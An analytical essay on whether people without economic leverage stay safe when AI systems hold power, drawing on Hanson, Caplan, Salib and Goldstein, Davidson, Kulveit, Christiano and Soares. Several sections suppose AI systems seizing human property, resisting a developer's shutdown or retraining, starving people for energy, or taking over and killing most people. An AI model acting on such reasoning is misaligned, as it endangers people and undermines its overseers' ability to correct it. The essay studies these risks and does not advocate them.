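The pension example works differently when AI systems hold power. A worker gives up 10 units now for help worth 30 to her in old age. An AI system that never retires would give up 10 and get nothing back, even if the scheme were certain to last. Withholding a pension also couldn't punish it, because it would never claim one.

AI systems can become obsolete, however. Suppose a system has a chance *r* that newer ones will overtake it, after which it will have to live on whatever they allow. If a rule protects everyone who has stopped being useful, and the rule has a chance *p* of surviving, the system gains by supporting people if

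30*rp* > 10, or *rp* > 1/3

A system with an even chance of becoming obsolete would contribute if the rule had more than a two-thirds chance of lasting. One with a 30% chance of becoming obsolete would never contribute. The rule also has to include people. AI systems could agree to look after only their own retired predecessors, which would take fewer resources, as Gulf governments support citizens and leave out the migrants who work beside them.

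### Retirement in someone else's country

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people might live among much more capable machines as retirees live in a foreign country. Someone choosing where to retire wants low prices, friends nearby and safety from thieves, and needn't ask whether the locals share her opinions. Hanson therefore argues that people should worry less about whether robots have the right values and more about whether they accept a common law. If robots settle disputes among themselves under the same law that protects people, they can't rob people without weakening a law they rely on.

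*Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) applies the idea to *ems*, computer copies of individual human brains. Trillions of ems would do all the work, and the economy would double about every month. People couldn't compete for jobs, but their investments would grow about as fast as the economy. Hanson says people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. For those with assets, he notes that "we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff" and hopes that ems would show the same restraint. Older ems, too inflexible to compete, would retire to a slower life and face the same dangers as people, so they would be people's allies in keeping the ems' civilisation stable.

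Caplan considers this argument much weaker than it looks. Because ems would think about a thousand times faster than people, many generations of them would pass in one human year. He calculates that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing everything people own, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be around 40%. That requires about 100 generations. With 25 em years to a generation and a thousand em years in each human year, there would be only 40 generations, and the chance would be 18%. It would still reach about 87% after ten human years.

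Hanson replied that he had offered a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He expected the age of ems to last only a year or two in human time, and could say little about what would come after it. Caplan's calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same in every generation, although respect for property might grow stronger the longer it lasted. Even so, to keep the total risk over 100 generations below 5%, the risk per generation would have to average about 0.05%, a tenth of Caplan's figure.

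In an online discussion of property after AI, one commenter questioned the comparison with retirees. Young people could gain by killing all retirees and sharing out their property, but the commenter said they don't because they hope to retire themselves, love their parents, and would find it hard to organise against people who already hold a lot of power. AI systems might lack the first two reasons, and if they were much cleverer than people, they might not find organising hard for long.

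Ems would fit the retirement comparison better than other AI systems. An em that remembered growing up in a human family might still love its parents, and it would expect to slow down one day. The AI systems companies now build are not copies of anyone's brain, so for them, Hanson's hope depends much more on shared law.

### Property that AI systems need too

Another participant in that discussion answered that AI systems would hesitate to rob people because someone else could later do the same to them. *The case for AI property rights* develops this reply with the example of Alaska, whose wealth is roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. They don't, partly because Americans care about Alaskans, but the essay puts more weight on the fear that a seizure would cause. Everyone would wonder who was next, and people would stop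 working and investing. AI systems unsure of their own future would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, even if people did nothing but collect dividends. Political parties that expect to lose office protect independent courts for much the same reason.

Suppose that people own 5% of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the systems took the 5% and shared it in proportion to what they already owned, each would become about 5.3% richer. But if the seizure created more than a 5% chance that a system would later lose everything in the same way, that system would do better, on average, to leave people alone. If people owned only 0.1%, an added risk of just over 0.1% would be enough. In this example, people are safer when they own a smaller share, because the systems would gain less by taking it.

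The essay lists the conditions under which its argument fails. A single AI system that suddenly overtook everyone else would have no rivals to fear. AI systems that could coordinate almost perfectly wouldn't need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and might agree to protect only property owned by AI systems. According to the essay, these conditions are less likely if many kinds of AI develop slowly and work in organisations alongside people. It gives the example of Amazon, which is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't take his ice cream.

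Past societies drew such lines more successfully than the essay suggests. Enslaved people and, for a long time, married women had few or no property rights in countries where other people's property was secure. In the 1830s the US government drove the Cherokees off their land. The essay calls this irrational, partly because it made other tribes less willing to trust American promises. But white settlers kept building farms, because they could see that they weren't in the group whose land was being taken. The difference between a person and an AI system would be at least as easy to see.

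AI systems could also take people's property without breaking the law. If they could vote, or wrote the rules, they could tax land according to its most profitable use. The commenter who doubted Hanson's comparison said his flat could hold several hundred server racks. If a data centre operator would pay $1 million a year for the space, a tax of even half that would force him out, even though everyone would be subject to the same tax. Shared law protects people only if they have some say in it, or if those who do have a say want them to stay.

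### Trade with people who are worse at everything

Salib and Goldstein (2026), who also defend democracy, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, because these rights would give the systems more reason to cooperate. Companies already have these rights. At present, a developer owns its AI system and can switch it off or retrain it if the system's goals turn out to be wrong. A capable system with such goals therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike before it can.

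Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In their example, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Promises of peace don't help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce them.

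Contracts allow much smaller promises that courts can enforce, such as computing power in exchange for a new medicine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. Peace then becomes a stable outcome, as long as neither side knows which trade will be the last. Mutual attack remains stable too, so each side must still believe that the other prefers peace.

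The example leaves out impatience, which more trades can offset only up to a point. Salib and Goldstein say that impatience would generally just mean more trades were necessary, but if each trade is worth less than 99.94% of the one before, the value of all future trades never reaches 5,000, however many there are. Future trades could be worth that much to a patient AI system that trades every day, but they might not be to one that expects to be strong enough to take everything next month.

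People must also have something to sell, and they might even if AI becomes better at every job. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it more slowly. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its buildings and save its chips for more valuable work. People don't need chips to live, so hiring them wouldn't use any up.

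If the system were short of energy, the result would be very different. People use energy for food and heating, and the system could do the same work as people with less. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve, and that their proposed rights provide no safety once people have nothing to offer. Their plan is therefore a way to preserve people's leverage for longer. It doesn't explain why AI systems would look after people who had none, and a woman too disabled to work would gain from it only indirectly, as she does from other people's leverage now.

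### Values in place of need

If AI systems have no selfish reason to protect people without leverage, how those people are treated depends on the goals of the systems or of whoever controls them. Davidson thinks most of the worry disappears if AI is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Owners could have AI systems invest for them, and leaders could ask honest AI advisers whether a policy would make them lose power. He guesses that a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power is about ten times more likely than people as a whole losing power despite aligned AI. He also thinks it could be a mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

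Kulveit replied that an AI system might be aligned to an institution rather than to any person. His example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name. Medieval kings helped decide what their customs officers collected and could spend the proceeds, but the present king has no such power. Kulveit argues that if a government's AI systems served the state in this way, officials might end up approving whatever the systems produced. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship.

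Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals, and why an AI system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. One reason to doubt that it would is that Ireland's Department of Education failed the children in industrial schools, whom it was supposed to protect. An AI system that learned how such a department behaved would learn something very different from the department's official aims. But the system might report what it saw more easily than an inspector did, if its designers allowed it to.

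One of Kulveit's co-authors described another way leaders might knowingly give up control. Someone might accept great wealth and power for a hundred years in return for letting an AI system do as it liked afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. Davidson replied that this involves misaligned AI, since a leader could instead hand over to a system that continued to serve her interests. The co-author thought the safer system might be less capable, so competition could push leaders towards the misaligned one.

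Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about whether people's values would last. Davidson expects that if people keep most of the money, AI systems will have to produce books, films and arguments that people want. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want. He notes that anonymous social media accounts, run by people with hardly any money, can influence some of the richest people in the world. This is a weakness in relying on norms. Britain's abolitionists changed their country's treatment of slaves largely by persuasion, and someone with better tools could persuade people to care less about one another.

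One participant in the exchange said that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people. Need usually gives bad rulers a reason to keep people alive, though not always. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, killed or starved around a fifth of a population whose labour they depended on. Without that need, a mistake in an AI system's values, or cruelty in the person who controls it, could do much more damage.

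### What it would cost

Weak concern for others can be enough if helping them is cheap. Paying $10,000 a year to each of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would cost about $83 trillion, or 69% of the current world output of roughly $120 trillion. If output were a hundred times larger, the same payment would take about 0.7%.

Since 1970, the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. Only a few meet that target, and in 2025 the main donors gave 0.26%. If AI's owners were about as generous as today's donor countries, each person would get less than $4,000 a year. That would be a large rise in income for the world's poorest people but a disaster for most Americans.

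But a single generous owner could pay for everyone. Someone who received 1% of the income in this larger economy would have $120 trillion a year. If power stays with people and many of them own a large share of capital, it seems fairly likely that at least one would want to do this. The others would have to allow it, and a government that wanted its citizens to depend on the state might not.

The calculation also assumes that prices stay the same. Duvenaud objects that people need land and energy, which may become more expensive as they are put to other uses in the machine economy. Suppose $2,000 of each person's $10,000 pays for land and energy, including what goes into food, and the remaining $8,000 pays for things that AI can supply using little of either. The table shows how the cost changes if output grows a hundredfold and the price of land and energy also rises.

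| Price of land and energy | Cost for each person | Share of the larger world output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $10,000 | 0.7% |
| 10 times higher | $28,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 times higher | $208,000 | 14% |

Even in the worst row, the share is much smaller than the 69% that the same standard of living would take today. But it is larger than any estimate of what Britain gave up to suppress the slave trade. A state that gave up that much could fall behind a rival that didn't. People who depended on a fixed cash payment would suffer first, because $10,000 wouldn't cover their food and heating. Those who owned land or stock in power companies would grow richer as prices rose, which is a good reason to give people assets as well as income.

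Prices might rise much less. Solar panels in deserts or in space could increase the supply of energy, and AI systems don't particularly need to be near cities or on good farmland. Duvenaud's objection is most serious after a long period of growth, when the machine economy has used the cheaper sites and the sites people occupy are among the few left.

### Whether slight kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers, argued in 2023 about what an AI system in full control would do. Soares expected a system with other goals to kill everyone, because it could use the materials and energy that keep people alive for those goals. Christiano replied that caring about people even a tiny amount would be enough for the system to spare them. He said humanity would spend a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year by his estimate, on many things people hardly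 care about, such as protecting the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in.

A trillionth of today's world output would support nobody. If the economy were about 700 billion times larger, a trillionth of its output would pay everyone now alive $10,000 a year. Reaching that size would take more than 900 years at 3% annual growth, but only a little over three years if the economy doubled every month, as Hanson imagines.

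The bargain looks less generous when measured in physical resources. A trillionth of the Sun's output is almost 20 times the energy people now get from fuels and power stations, but only about a 450th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI system willing to give up that trillionth for people could keep them alive in an enclosed habitat. To leave the Earth in sunlight, it would have to give up about half a billionth of the Sun's output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works with Soares, has compared this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Losing it would make no difference to his fortune, but he still wouldn't give it to everyone who asked. Yet very rich people do give away far more than $77, so the comparison supports Soares only if the AI system doesn't care about people at all.

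Soares's main reply was that caring slightly about people, in the way they would want, is a very specific trait. Human kindness came from a particular evolutionary history, which AI systems don't share. A system might end up caring about something close to people's welfare without caring about what people want. Similarly, dog lovers have bred pugs, whose flat faces make it hard for them to breathe. An AI system that liked people might keep a few of them, or alter them until they were easier to please.

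Christiano didn't think kindness would make an AI takeover safe. He put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that killed most people at 11%, so he expected about half of takeovers to kill most people. People could die in the fighting, or because the AI system still considered them a threat, before its kindness could make a difference.

How people treat animals gives each explanation some support. Californians voted to give hens more space when it cost them very little, and the hens didn't have to earn it. But hens occupy little that people want. Wild animals usually lose their land when people need it for crops, although most people wish them well.
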